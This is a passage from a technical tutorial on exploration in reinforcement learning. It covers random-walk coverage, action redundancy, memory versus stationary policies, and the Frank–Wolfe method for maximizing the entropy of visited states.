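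Liu and Brunskill see the same chain structure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get through several rooms full of traps and returns to the start after dying. The game was notoriously hard for agents that explore by taking occasional random actions. Other games also restart the player, but Liu and Brunskill point out that in Pong, for example, the restart points are spread more evenly over the states, which breaks the chain. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) also compares Montezuma's Revenge to a chain, in this case one where a wrong action ends the run. The number of runs that a randomly exploring agent needs there grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

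### Slow spreading

Random actions can also cover little ground when nothing sends the agent back. Suppose an agent on an endless line steps left or right with equal probability. Each step adds 1 to the variance of its position, so after $M$ steps the standard deviation is $\sqrt M$. After 10,000 steps, that is only 100 positions, because most of the left and right steps cancel out.

The number of distinct positions visited grows at the same rate. *Number of distinct sites visited by a subdiffusive random walker* (2007) gives the average after $M$ steps as $\sqrt{8M/\pi}$, with a correction that is negligible for long walks. For 10,000 steps that is about 160 positions, while an agent that always steps right visits 10,001, counting the starting point. The random walker needs four times as many steps to visit twice as many positions.

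Poor coverage is mainly a problem in long corridors and is much milder in open spaces. According to *Full distribution of the number of distinct sites visited by a random walker* (2025), a random walker on a flat grid visits about $\pi M/\ln M$ distinct cells on average in $M$ steps, or roughly 3,000 cells in 10,000 steps. In three or more dimensions, a fixed fraction of all steps reaches new positions.

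Joining the ends of the line makes a ring of 1,000 positions. Each position receives half the probability of each of its two neighbours, so the long-run distribution is uniform and state-visitation entropy reaches its maximum of about 9.97 bits. But in a run of 10,000 steps, the agent still visits only about 160 positions, or 16% of the ring.

An agent acting at random takes $n(n-1)/2$ steps on average to visit every position on a ring of $n$ positions, or 499,500 steps for 1,000 positions. When it has just reached its $k$th new position, it stands at one end of a stretch of $k$ visited positions and needs $k$ steps on average to leave the stretch at either end. Adding these steps from $k = 1$ to $n-1$ gives the total. The average number of steps needed to visit every state is called the cover time. *The Cover Time of Deterministic Random Walks* (Friedrich and Sauerwald, 2010) likewise lists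 a cover time of order $n^2$ for the ring. It lists order $n\log^2 n$ for a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and order $n\log n$ when every state leads directly to every other.

So the same policy gives perfect coverage of the ring in the long run but poor coverage in 10,000 steps, and any claim about coverage needs to include a time horizon. Starting each run at a random position would hide the problem, as it did for the coin-tosser, because the visitation distribution would be uniform from the first step even though each run would still visit only about 160 positions.

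Slow spreading is still a much smaller obstacle than resetting. On a ring of 16 positions, the random walker takes 120 steps on average to visit every position, compared with 65,534 for the 16-state chain.

### Different actions, same result

In both the chain and the ring, the two actions nearly always lead to different states. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) studies actions that lead to the same state. In its example, an agent has three actions, two of which are redundant because they lead to the same next state.

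| Probabilities of the three actions | Action entropy | Next-state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The uniform policy has the highest action entropy, but it sends the agent to the shared state two thirds of the time. Giving each of the two actions that lead there a probability of one quarter makes the two destinations equally likely. Dividing that combined half differently between the two actions changes only the action entropy, so two policies can differ by half a bit of action entropy and still send the agent to each destination with the same probability.

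Baram and colleagues therefore propose maximizing transition entropy, the quantity in the last column of the table. To see how it relates to the agent's actions, let $P(s' \mid s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under policy $\pi$. For any action $a$ that can lead to $s'$,

$$-\log P(s' \mid s,\pi) = -\log P(s' \mid s,a) + \log\frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,\pi)}$$

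Averaging over next states and then over actions turns the left side into transition entropy and splits it in two:

$$H(P(\cdot \mid s,\pi)) = \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,H(P(\cdot \mid s,a))}_{\text{environment noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid s,\pi)\big)}_{\text{action redundancy}}$$

The noise term, summed over time steps, also appeared in the formula for trajectory entropy. The other term measures how much each action's results differ from the policy's average result. Baram and colleagues call it action redundancy, which is confusing because the term is large when redundancy is low and zero when all the actions do the same thing.

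In a deterministic environment the noise term is zero, and the divergence for an action is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all actions with the same result. In the example, under the uniform policy, the divergence is $\log_2\tfrac32 \approx 0.58$ bits for each of the two redundant actions and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits for the remaining action. The average is 0.92 bits, which equals the next-state entropy in the table.

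The redundancy term is also the mutual information between the action and the next state, meaning the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This gives a more direct comparison with action entropy:

$$\text{transition entropy} = \text{environment noise} + H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s,s')$$

The last term is the uncertainty about which action the agent took, given the states before and after it. It measures the part of the action entropy that comes from redundant actions and doesn't add to the variety of next states. Under the uniform policy in the example, two thirds of moves go to the shared state. Each of these moves leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the action, so the term averages 0.67 bits. Subtracting this from 1.58 again gives 0.92.

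### What Baram and colleagues found

Baram and colleagues drop the noise term, which is hard to estimate. They consider it attractive for pure exploration but undesirable for an agent that should control its environment. To estimate the other term, they train a network to guess the action from the states before and after it. The agent's bonus is $\log q(a \mid s,s') - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, where $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the action taken. The bonus is high if the next state makes the action easy to identify. The method doesn't need a model that predicts next states.

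They first test this in a grid of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner, the only reward is at the top left, and each run lasts at most 100 steps. The actions are up, down, left, and $n$ identical copies of "right". As $n$ grows, soft actor-critic stops reaching the reward, and a map of its visits shows that it stays near its starting corner. The modified agent, MinRed SAC (for "minimum redundancy"), still reaches the reward, and at $n = 35$ its choice of actions is far from uniform.

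The uniform-random policy fails because, with 35 copies of "right", it goes right 92% of the time and left less than 3% of the time. Its action entropy is $\log_2 38 \approx 5.25$ bits, up from 2 bits with a single copy, but in a cell with four open sides, the entropy of the next state falls from 2 bits to 0.52. Monitoring only action entropy would therefore not reveal that the agent was stuck against a wall. The layout exaggerates the harm, since the extra actions all push away from the goal. If the goal were on the right, the same redundancy might have helped.

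Baram and colleagues create redundancy in Atari games by replacing the original actions with all possible pairs of them. This gives 16 actions in Breakout and 36 in three other games. They also test Seaquest with its original 18 actions, which they expect to contain redundancy already. The baseline is DQN, a standard method that explores by occasionally taking uniformly random actions and has no entropy bonus. Their version, MinRed DQN, scores better than DQN in these tests, by a wide margin in some games.

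The Atari results are weaker evidence about coverage than the four-room test because they are scores, with no count of visited states. Whenever the agent takes an action, MinRed DQN also stores copies of the experience with that action replaced by each one the network considers equivalent. The agent therefore learns more from each real step, which could raise its score even if it visited the same states as before.

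The third set of experiments also measures reward, using simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the standard tasks, where the robot earns reward for every bit of progress, MinRed SAC performs about as well as soft actor-critic. It does significantly better in versions where the reward starts only after the robot has covered a certain distance. This is what we would expect if redundancy mainly hurts exploration, because a steady reward guides the agent whether or not it explores well.

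Later methods remove redundant actions from the set the agent can choose from. *No Prior Mask* (2023) learns which actions to mask, without using any reward, and *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) identifies redundant actions by how little they change the distribution of the next state. After these actions are removed, choosing uniformly among the rest comes closer to choosing uniformly among next states.

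Neither approach would fix the reset chain. Baram and colleagues call transition entropy a "myopic proxy" for state entropy because it measures only one step at a time. In the reset chain, the only redundant actions are in the last state, where both lead back to state 1, so the transition entropy there is zero. An agent that maximizes transition entropy over the long run therefore has a reason to avoid the last state. With $\gamma$ close to 1, it moves forward from the second-to-last state only about a third of the time, so it reaches the end of the chain even less often than the uniform-random policy does.

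### Many motors, little movement

In robots and simulated bodies, actions are rarely exact duplicates, but several motors or muscles often pull on the same joint. Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, work out the effect on random exploration. Suppose $n$ small motors replace a single motor, each with $1/n$ of its maximum force. If each motor's noise is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$ on the scale of the original motor, the variance of the total force is

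$$\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

When many motors act on the same joint, their random pushes and pulls mostly cancel, so the joint hardly moves. Increasing the noise helps only up to a point, because each motor has a maximum force.

Schumacher and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, moving it by noise alone for 50 runs of 1,000 steps. They then split each joint's control into many parts whose average determined the force, raising the number of actions from 2 to as many as 600. As the number grew, the hand covered less of its reachable area, even though they tuned the noise separately for each number of actions. Coverage also fell with more actions when the noise was correlated over time. A learning rule that produces coordinated movements across the motors covered the full area in every case.

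Action entropy, by contrast, rises with the number of actions. If each action is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, it contributes 1 bit, so going from 2 actions to 600 raises the total from 2 bits to 600. But with 300 independent controls per joint, the random actions partly cancel, which reduces the typical size of the random force by a factor of about 17. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) describes the same cancellation in muscle-driven simulations, where independent noise on each muscle produces little variation in behaviour.

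Even without any redundancy, an agent's dynamics can suppress movement in one direction. In *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023) had agents push a point mass across a plane to a goal, and gradually weakened the agents' control over sideways movement. Soft actor-critic solved the task with normal dynamics. As sideways control weakened, it explored too little sideways, and its performance declined until it failed completely. The task was still solvable, because the agent that Berrueta and colleagues designed, which spreads out its sequence of states instead of its actions, continued to succeed. They also prove that maximizing a policy's entropy does not, in general, maximize the entropy of the agent's state transitions.

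### When random action is enough

If the environment is deterministic and no two actions in a state lead to the same next state, then the next state determines the action. The noise and the waste are both zero, so transition entropy equals action entropy, as Baram and colleagues also prove. The uniform-random policy then maximizes both in every state. Coverage can still be poor, as in the reset chain, which meets the condition everywhere except in its last state.

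Long-run coverage depends on how much probability each state receives. Under the uniform-random policy, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P_u(s,s') = \frac1A\sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)$$

A long-run distribution $d$ has to reproduce itself after one more step, so $d(s') = \sum_s d(s)\,P_u(s,s')$. Setting $d(s) = 1/S$ for all $S$ states turns this into

$$\sum_s P_u(s,s') = 1 \quad\text{for every } s'$$

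In the long run, the agent spends an equal share of its time in every state, which maximizes state-visitation entropy, when two conditions hold. First, every state must receive as much total probability as it sends out. The transition matrix is then doubly stochastic, meaning that its rows and columns each add up to 1. Second, the environment must be irreducible, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Two separate rings meet the first condition but not the second, because the agent never leaves the ring it started in.

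In a deterministic environment, you can check this by drawing an arrow for each action from each state and counting the arrows into each state. There must be exactly $A$. On the ring, every position has two arrows out and two in. Of the 32 arrows in the 16-state reset chain, 17 point to state 1 and one points to each of the other 15 states.

In many grid worlds, the transition matrix $P_u$ under uniformly random actions is doubly stochastic. If an agent can move in four directions and stays put when it hits a wall, each cell receives a quarter of the probability from each open side and a quarter from itself for each wall, which adds up to one. Liu and Brunskill describe a broader class of environments with "locally symmetric" actions, where each action that leads from one state to another is matched by an action that leads back with the same probability. If every state also has the same number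 of actions, $P_u$ is symmetric and therefore doubly stochastic. They argue that Pong roughly fits this description, which may explain why random exploration works there, but they reduce the game to the angle at which the ball arrives and ignore its speed.

The conditions on the long run leave open how long the agent needs. Liu and Brunskill bound the number of steps $L$ after which the uniform-random policy has, with probability at least one half, tried every action in every state:

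$$L \le 8A\ln(4SA)\left(\frac{2\ln(2/d_{\min})}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\lambda}} + 1\right)\sum_s \frac{1}{d(s)}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest long-run share of time spent in any state. The sum at the end is larger when some states are rarely visited. It is $16^2 = 256$ for 16 equally visited states and about 131,000 for the reset chain. $\lambda$ is small when the environment has a bottleneck, a boundary that the agent seldom crosses. On the ring of 1,000 positions, for example, an agent in one half crosses into the other on 0.2% of its steps. If neither the rarest state's share nor the crossing rate at the narrowest bottleneck is exponentially small in the size of the environment, random exploration takes polynomial time.

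A random walk avoids the exponential delays of the reset chain if every state has as many arrows in as out. *Random Walk on Directed Dynamic Graphs* (2011) notes that the general bound on cover time is exponential when connections can be one-way, but polynomial when the arrows are balanced like this. *Sensitivity of mixing times in Eulerian digraphs* (Boczkowski, Peres and Sousi, 2016) proves that if all states also have the same number of outgoing arrows, the expected time to see $k$ different states is at most a constant times $k^2$.

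Redundant actions can also speed up coverage. Suppose an agent on the ring of 1,000 positions has three actions, two of which move it clockwise and one anticlockwise. Each position has three arrows in and three out, so the uniform-random policy still covers the ring evenly in the long run. The next-state entropy is 0.92 bits, below the 1 bit of the balanced walk. But the agent drifts clockwise by an average of one position every three steps, so it visits every position in about 3,000 steps, compared with 499,500 for the balanced walk.

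## When a deterministic policy gives full coverage

On the 16-state reset chain, an agent that always moves forward visits every state equally often, although its action entropy is zero. The same holds wherever an agent can follow a cycle that passes through each of the $N$ states once. Each state then receives $1/N$ of the visits, so state-visitation entropy reaches its maximum, $\log N$. Where no such cycle exists, the agent needs random actions or memory to keep visiting every state.

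### Cycles through every state

In a deterministic environment, a deterministic stationary policy gives each state exactly one successor. With a finite number $N$ of states, the agent eventually revisits a state and then repeats the same cycle. In the long run, it spends equal time in each of the cycle's $L$ states, so the entropy over visited states is $\log L$. This entropy equals $\log N$ exactly when the cycle includes every state.

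Mathematicians call this a Hamiltonian cycle, after William Rowan Hamilton, in whose Icosian Game players had to visit 20 connected cities once each and return to the start. In *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures*, Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2018) treat the problem as a Markov decision process in which the cities are states and the roads are actions. Solving Hamilton's puzzle then means finding a deterministic policy with a long-run state-visitation entropy of $\log_2 20$, about 4.32 bits.

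Finding such a deterministic stationary policy can be hard. Eshragh and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. Maximizing state-visitation entropy is much easier if the designer allows random policies and knows the transition rule. Hazan and colleagues point out that it then becomes a convex optimization problem over visitation distributions, so every local optimum is a global optimum.

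The value $\log N$ applies to long-run averages. With discounting, states near the start get a larger share. Along a cycle, each state's share is $\gamma$ times that of the state before it, so for states numbered from 0 to $N-1$,

$$d(i) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^i}{1-\gamma^N}$$

For 16 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting state gets 12.3% of the discounted weight and the last state gets 2.5%. The entropy is 3.84 bits instead of 4, and it rises to 3.998 bits with $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy could reach 4 bits from a fixed start, because the first step has 10% of the weight and 4 bits requires each state to have exactly 6.25%. An assessor who sees 3.84 bits should therefore check the discount factor before concluding that the agent neglects some states.

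### A line that calls for randomness or memory

Three states, A, B and C, lie on a line. From A or C, the agent can only move to B. From B, it can move to either A or C. No cycle visits each state exactly once, because the agent has to pass through B whenever it moves between A and C.

A deterministic stationary policy makes the same choice at B every time, so it moves back and forth between B and one end. It covers only two states, and the entropy over visited states is 1 bit. If the agent makes a fair random choice at B, it spends half its time there and a quarter at each end, which raises the entropy to 1.5 bits. No policy can reach a higher entropy in the long run, since every policy spends every other step at B.

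An agent with memory can get the same 1.5 bits without randomness. It remembers which end it visited last and goes to the other one, repeating the sequence B, A, B, C. Its visitation distribution is the same as that of the agent that chooses at random.

### Matching any visitation distribution

The line illustrates a general result. For any policy, including one with memory, there is a stationary policy with the same discounted visitation distribution. Hazan and colleagues use this result to justify searching only among stationary policies. The matching policy copies how often the original takes each action in each state:

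$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{d(s)}$$

On the line, the alternating agent is at B half the time and goes left from B on a quarter of all steps. Dividing one quarter by one half gives a one-half probability of going left from B, the same as a fair coin flip.

To see why this works, consider how the agent can come to be in a state $s'$. Either it starts there, or it arrives from some state $s$ by some action $a$. Every policy's visitation distribution therefore satisfies

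$$d(s') = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. Memory makes no difference here, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Replacing $d(s,a)$ with $d(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s)$ turns this into the equation for the visitation distribution of $\pi'$. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so $\pi'$ visits the states exactly as often as the original policy.

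The matching policy depends on the discount factor. If the alternating agent starts at B and goes left first, its left turns come at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, and its right turns two steps later. The matching policy then goes left with probability $1/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 55% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and approaches one half as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) proves a general version that also covers infinite sets of states and actions. The paper's example shows that the matching policy preserves the average number of visits but not the number in each run. An agent has a single state and two actions, one that returns it to that state and one that ends the run. The original policy always loops three times and then stops. Without discounting, the matching policy stops with probability 1/4 at every step. The agent makes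 four visits on average under both policies, but under the original it makes exactly four in every run, while under the matching policy a quarter of runs have only one visit.

The match can fail without discounting if runs never end. For example, an agent starts in room A, tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or move to room B, and then never moves again. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the matching policy leaves A with a probability of about 1% at each step and never leaves B. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probability of leaving A falls to zero. The formula applied to long-run averages gives a policy that never leaves A, while the original agent ends up in B half the time.

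Mutti and colleagues report the corresponding result for runs of fixed length, where the matching policy may need to depend on the time step as well as the state. The policy $\pi'_t(a \mid s) = d_t(s,a)/d_t(s)$ matches the state distribution at every step as well as the average.

The result also applies to stored experience. If an agent changes its policy between runs, Laroche and colleagues treat the collected data as coming from a mixture of the policies it used. There is a single stationary policy with the same expected visits as the mixture. Many different behaviours can therefore produce uniform coverage in a replay pool, including one in which no individual run covers much of the environment.

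### Coverage within a single run

Mutti and colleagues argue that this matching result hides the value of memory. In their two-room example, the memoryless agent goes around the same room twice in half of its runs. (The paper describes going left twice, going right twice and going once each way as equally likely, but two independent fair choices give one of each half the time.) Repeating a room halves the number of states visited, which lowers the entropy of that run by about 1 bit, or about half a bit on average across all runs.

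Mutti and colleagues prove that there is always a deterministic policy with memory that maximizes the entropy of the states visited in a single run. If the state is redefined to include the history, this entropy becomes an ordinary reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal. That policy's choices can depend on the history, so it may need memory in the original environment.

They measure the cost of lacking memory by the "regret-to-go". This is the final entropy that the best policy can expect from a given point in a run, minus what the policy in question can expect from the same point. For the optimal policy with memory it is zero after any history. For a memoryless policy, it is positive whenever the policy randomizes and only one of its actions is optimal. In a deterministic environment, a policy that picks the best action with probability $p$ has an expected loss of at least

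$$(1-p)\,(H^* - H_2^*)$$

where $H^*$ is the highest final entropy still attainable and $H_2^*$ is the highest attainable after a wrong choice.

On the line, consider runs of four visits that start at B, so that the agent chooses an end twice. If it alternates, it visits both ends in every run and always scores 1.5 bits. If it picks each end with equal probability, it visits both ends half the time, for 1.5 bits, and the same end twice otherwise, for 1 bit, so its expected score is 1.25 bits. The whole loss comes from the second choice, where $p$ is one half and returning to the same end lowers the score by half a bit, so the bound of 0.25 bits is exact.

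### A clock can replace memory

An agent without memory can also reach 1.5 bits on this line if its policy depends on the time step, for example by going left on its first choice and right on its third step. More generally, if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a deterministic policy produces the same run every time. The time step then determines the whole history, so a policy that depends on state and time can do anything a deterministic policy with memory can do.

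Noise makes memory more useful. Suppose each move from B goes the wrong way 10% of the time. An agent with memory can aim for whichever end it has not yet visited. It succeeds in 90% of runs, so its expected entropy over visited states in a run is 1.45 bits. An agent with only a clock aims left and then right. It visits both ends if both moves succeed or both fail, which happens in 82% of runs and gives 1.41 bits. A stationary agent that chooses at random still gets 1.25 bits.

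An agent that sees only the current state and the time step gains nothing by randomizing. Its choice for a given state and time step enters the probability of a run at most once, so the expected single-run entropy is linear in that choice. Moving all the probability to the best action therefore can't lower the expected entropy. A stationary agent can benefit from randomizing because it applies the same choice every time it returns to a state, and randomness lets it take a different action on the next visit.

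This qualifies part of the paper's explanation. Mutti and colleagues count time-dependent policies as memoryless, and one of their lemmas implies that the best memoryless policy must randomize wherever the right action depends on the history. The noisy line is a counterexample to that lemma. Their theorem about deterministic policies with memory does not depend on the lemma, and their numerical tests compare policies with memory to stationary ones, for which the explanation fits.

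### The cost of finding the best policy

Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Their proof starts from 3SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical conditions. The problem is NP-hard even in deterministic environments, by a simpler argument. In a run of $N$ visits to an environment with $N$ states, single-run entropy equals $\log N$ only if the agent visits each state exactly once, and deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete.

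The direct method treats every history as a separate state. With $S$ states and $T$ steps there can be $S^T$ histories, or 19,683 for three states and nine steps. The final entropy depends only on how often the agent visited each state, so the agent needs to track only the visit counts and its current position. For three states and nine visits, there are only 55 possible sets of final counts. Tracking counts helps when there are few states, but the number of possible sets of counts still grows exponentially with the number of states.

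Mutti and colleagues run their numerical tests in environments small enough to solve exactly, each with three states and two actions. Over 100 runs, they compare the best stationary policy with the best policy that has memory.

- In 3State, with runs of nine steps, the best strategy is to go left after arriving in the middle from the right, and right after arriving from the left. The policy with memory does this every time. The stationary policy chooses at random in the middle and often takes a worse path.
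- In River Swim, with runs of ten steps, the hard part is reaching the far state. Both policies are equally good at this, but only the one with memory then balances its visits to the other states.

The difference in River Swim must eventually shrink as runs get longer, though it may first grow, as Mutti and colleagues expect. If a stationary policy keeps returning to every state, its visit frequencies approach its visitation distribution, which, by the matching result, can be as even as any policy allows. On the A-B-C line, the advantage of alternation over a fair choice falls from 0.25 bits for four visits to 0.10 bits for nine.

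Pooling several runs has a similar effect. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) studies objectives computed from the combined visits of $n$ runs. It bounds the loss from instead optimizing the usual average over infinitely many runs, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The bound assumes that the objective never changes too steeply. Entropy does when a state's share of visits is close to zero, so for entropy the bound is only a guide. For ten runs of four visits on the line, a fair choice gives about 1.48 bits, compared with 1.25 for a single run. The relevant $n$ is the number of runs the agent will make in use. A robot that trains on thousands of simulated runs may get only one in the real world.

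### Cheaper ways to use memory

An agent can often get most of the benefit without the optimal policy. Mutti and colleagues suggest remembering only the last few states. A window of two states is enough in 3State, but in River Swim any window shorter than the whole run causes some loss. Another option is a score for each state that rises with every visit and fades over time. They also suggest recurrent neural networks, which can learn what to remember, and a tree search that simulates possible continuations before each move but needs a simulator or a good model of the environment. They leave testing all these methods to future work.

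For long runs in deterministic environments, one simple rule comes with a guarantee. *Rotor Walks and Markov Chains* (Holroyd and Propp, 2009) studies a walker that leaves each state by its exits in a fixed rotation instead of choosing at random. An exit can appear several times in the rotation, so the walker can reproduce any probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. Alternation at B is the case with two equally frequent exits. The walker needs to remember only its place in each state's rotation.

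If the random walk has finitely many states and can reach any state from any other, the rotor walk's share of visits to each state differs from the random walk's long-run share by at most a constant divided by the number of steps $t$. The random walk's own error typically shrinks only as $1/\sqrt t$. In 10,000 steps on the line, the alternating agent makes 5,000 choices at B and visits A and C equally often. An agent that chooses randomly typically visits one of them about 70 more times than the other.

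A designer can therefore compute a good visitation distribution, derive the stationary policy that produces it, and replace that policy's random choices with rotations. If the original policy has poor coverage, the rotations preserve that too. For example, if rotations replaced the uniform-random policy on the reset chain, the agent would still reach the last state just as rarely.

### Where the agent is at a given moment

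All of these deterministic policies spread visits over time. If the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the agent's position at any time step is predictable, so the state distribution at each step has zero entropy, whether or not the policy uses memory. The night guard's fixed round covers eight rooms evenly, but a thief who knows the round can work out where the guard is at any minute.

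To make its position unpredictable, the agent needs random actions. The state at time $t$ is part of the run up to that time, and the entropy of a part cannot exceed the entropy of the whole. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the entropy of the run comes only from the action choices. If $h_k$ is everything the agent has observed up to step $k$, then

$$H(d_t) \;\le\; \sum_{k<t}\mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid h_k))\right]$$

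The entropy of the agent's position at step $t$ cannot exceed the action entropy accumulated before that step. Tiapkin and colleagues prove a related but looser bound. They show that the sum of per-step entropies over state-action pairs is at most the length of the run times the trajectory entropy.

The bound depends on total action entropy, so the agent doesn't have to keep acting at random. Suppose an agent on a ring of 16 states can wait or move forward. It waits for a uniformly random number of steps from 0 to 15, then moves forward forever. The random delay contributes 4 bits of action entropy in total. From step 15 onward, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the 16 states, so its state entropy is also 4 bits and meets the bound exactly. Its average action entropy per step approaches zero as the run gets longer.

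Accumulated action entropy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of coverage. On the reset chain, the uniform-random policy accumulates 15 bits of action entropy in 15 steps, but the entropy of its position is just under 2 bits. On the line, an agent that starts at B is back at B on every even step, however randomly it chooses between the ends.

The table compares five policies on the line over four visits starting at B. For agents with memory, action entropy is the uncertainty about the next action given everything the agent remembers. The first and third columns are averages over the four visits.

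| Policy at B | Action entropy | State-visitation entropy | Per-step entropy | Single-run state entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Fair choice each time | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.25 bits |
| Left, then right | 0 bits | 1.5 bits | 0 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Random first choice, then the same end again | 0.25 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
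| Random first choice, then the other end | 0.25 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

The last policy reaches the highest possible value on all three measures of visited states, with half the action entropy of a policy that makes a fair choice each time. Its one random choice makes its position unpredictable, and its memory ensures that it visits both ends.

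## How to maximize the entropy of visited states

On the three-state line, the best policy spends half its time at B and a quarter at each end, which is easy to work out by hand. In a larger environment, an algorithm has to find the best policy, but standard reinforcement learning algorithms only maximize a reward. Methods for maximizing state-visitation entropy therefore turn the problem into a series of ordinary reward problems, or look for a faster approach that avoids solving them.

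### Why one fixed reward is not enough

The natural reward for visiting a state, $-\log d(s)$, changes with the policy. Suppose a designer already knows the best distribution on the line and fixes the rewards to match it, with 2 bits at each end and 1 bit at B. The best policy, which chooses its direction at random, then earns an average of 1.5 bits per step. A policy that always goes left never visits C but earns the same average, because it also spends every other step at B.

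*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies as maximizing the entropy of visited states. A fixed reward always has an optimal deterministic policy, but maximizing this entropy sometimes requires a random one.

Updating the reward after every change of policy can instead make the agent oscillate. If the agent always goes left, C becomes the most valuable state, so the agent switches to always going right. A then becomes the most valuable state, and the agent switches back. The agent can keep alternating forever without any of its policies exceeding 1 bit. Adamczyk and colleagues observed oscillations in methods that recompute the reward from the latest policy, and had to blend each new reward with earlier ones to get stable results.

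### Two ways to average policies

Entropy is concave in the visitation distribution, so a standard convex solver can find the distribution with the highest entropy in a small, known environment. But an agent acts through a policy, and Hazan and colleagues prove that entropy is not concave in the policy.

Their counterexample has six states: a start, two middle states and three final states. The agent has two actions. The following probabilities produce the effect:

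| Policy | Chance of going up at the start | From the upper middle state | From the lower middle state | Shares of final states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | Always to 1 | 1/2 to 2, 1/2 to 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 to 1, 1/2 to 2 | Always to 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 3/4 to 1, 1/4 to 2 | 1/4 to 2, 3/4 to 3 | 3/8, 1/4, 3/8 |

The agent stays in the final state it reaches, so with a discount factor close to 1, almost all the weight falls on the final states. Both original policies reach each final state with equal probability, which gives an entropy of 1.585 bits. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy with an entropy of only 1.561 bits, so the entropy of visited states is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

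A mixture, which draws one of the two policies at the start of each run, avoids this loss. Its visitation distribution is the average of the two original distributions, so the final states again get a third each. An algorithm that combines policies this way can use the concavity of entropy without solving for the visitation distribution directly.

### The algorithm, step by step

Hazan and colleagues use the conditional gradient method, also known as the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. It starts from any policy and repeats four steps:

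1. Estimate the visitation distribution $d$ of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy, meaning how fast the entropy would rise if that state's share of visits grew. Up to a constant, this is $-\log d(s)$.
3. Use an ordinary planning or learning algorithm to find a policy that earns close to the maximum of this reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight $\eta$, and multiply the weights of all the earlier policies by $1-\eta$.

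A state with no visits would have an infinite reward, so the version for entropy adds a small constant $\sigma$ to the probability inside the logarithm.

If the initial policy on the line always goes left, it spends half its time at A, half at B and none at C. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the reward is about 4.6 at C and $-0.3$ at A and B, so the planner returns the policy that always goes right. With $\eta = 1/2$, the mixture weights the two policies equally and spends a quarter of its time at A, half at B and a quarter at C. After this single step, the entropy of visited states is 1.5 bits, which is the optimum.

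Both policies are deterministic, so the only randomness is in which one the agent draws at the start. The method has maximized its objective, but in any single run the agent just moves back and forth between B and one end. Each run therefore covers only two of the three states and has a state entropy of 1 bit.

The choice of $\eta = 1/2$ was lucky. With $\eta = 0.1$, the algorithm adds the rightward policy seven times in a row, which brings its weight to 52% and the entropy to 1.499 bits. After that, it alternates between the two policies, and the weights stay near one half.

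To see why the method works in general, let $g_k$ be the gap between the best possible entropy and that of the mixture after $k$ rounds. A concave function lies below its tangent, so the tangent at the current mixture promises an improvement of at least $g_k$ for the best distribution. The planner's policy does at least as well on the tangent, apart from planning errors. Moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it therefore closes about a fraction $\eta$ of the gap:

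$$g_{k+1} \le (1-\eta)\,g_k + \eta^2\beta + \text{errors from estimation and planning}$$

The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope can change. If $\eta$ is large, the $\eta^2\beta$ term allows the mixture to overshoot, as on the line, while a small $\eta$ makes progress slow.

### What the guarantee covers

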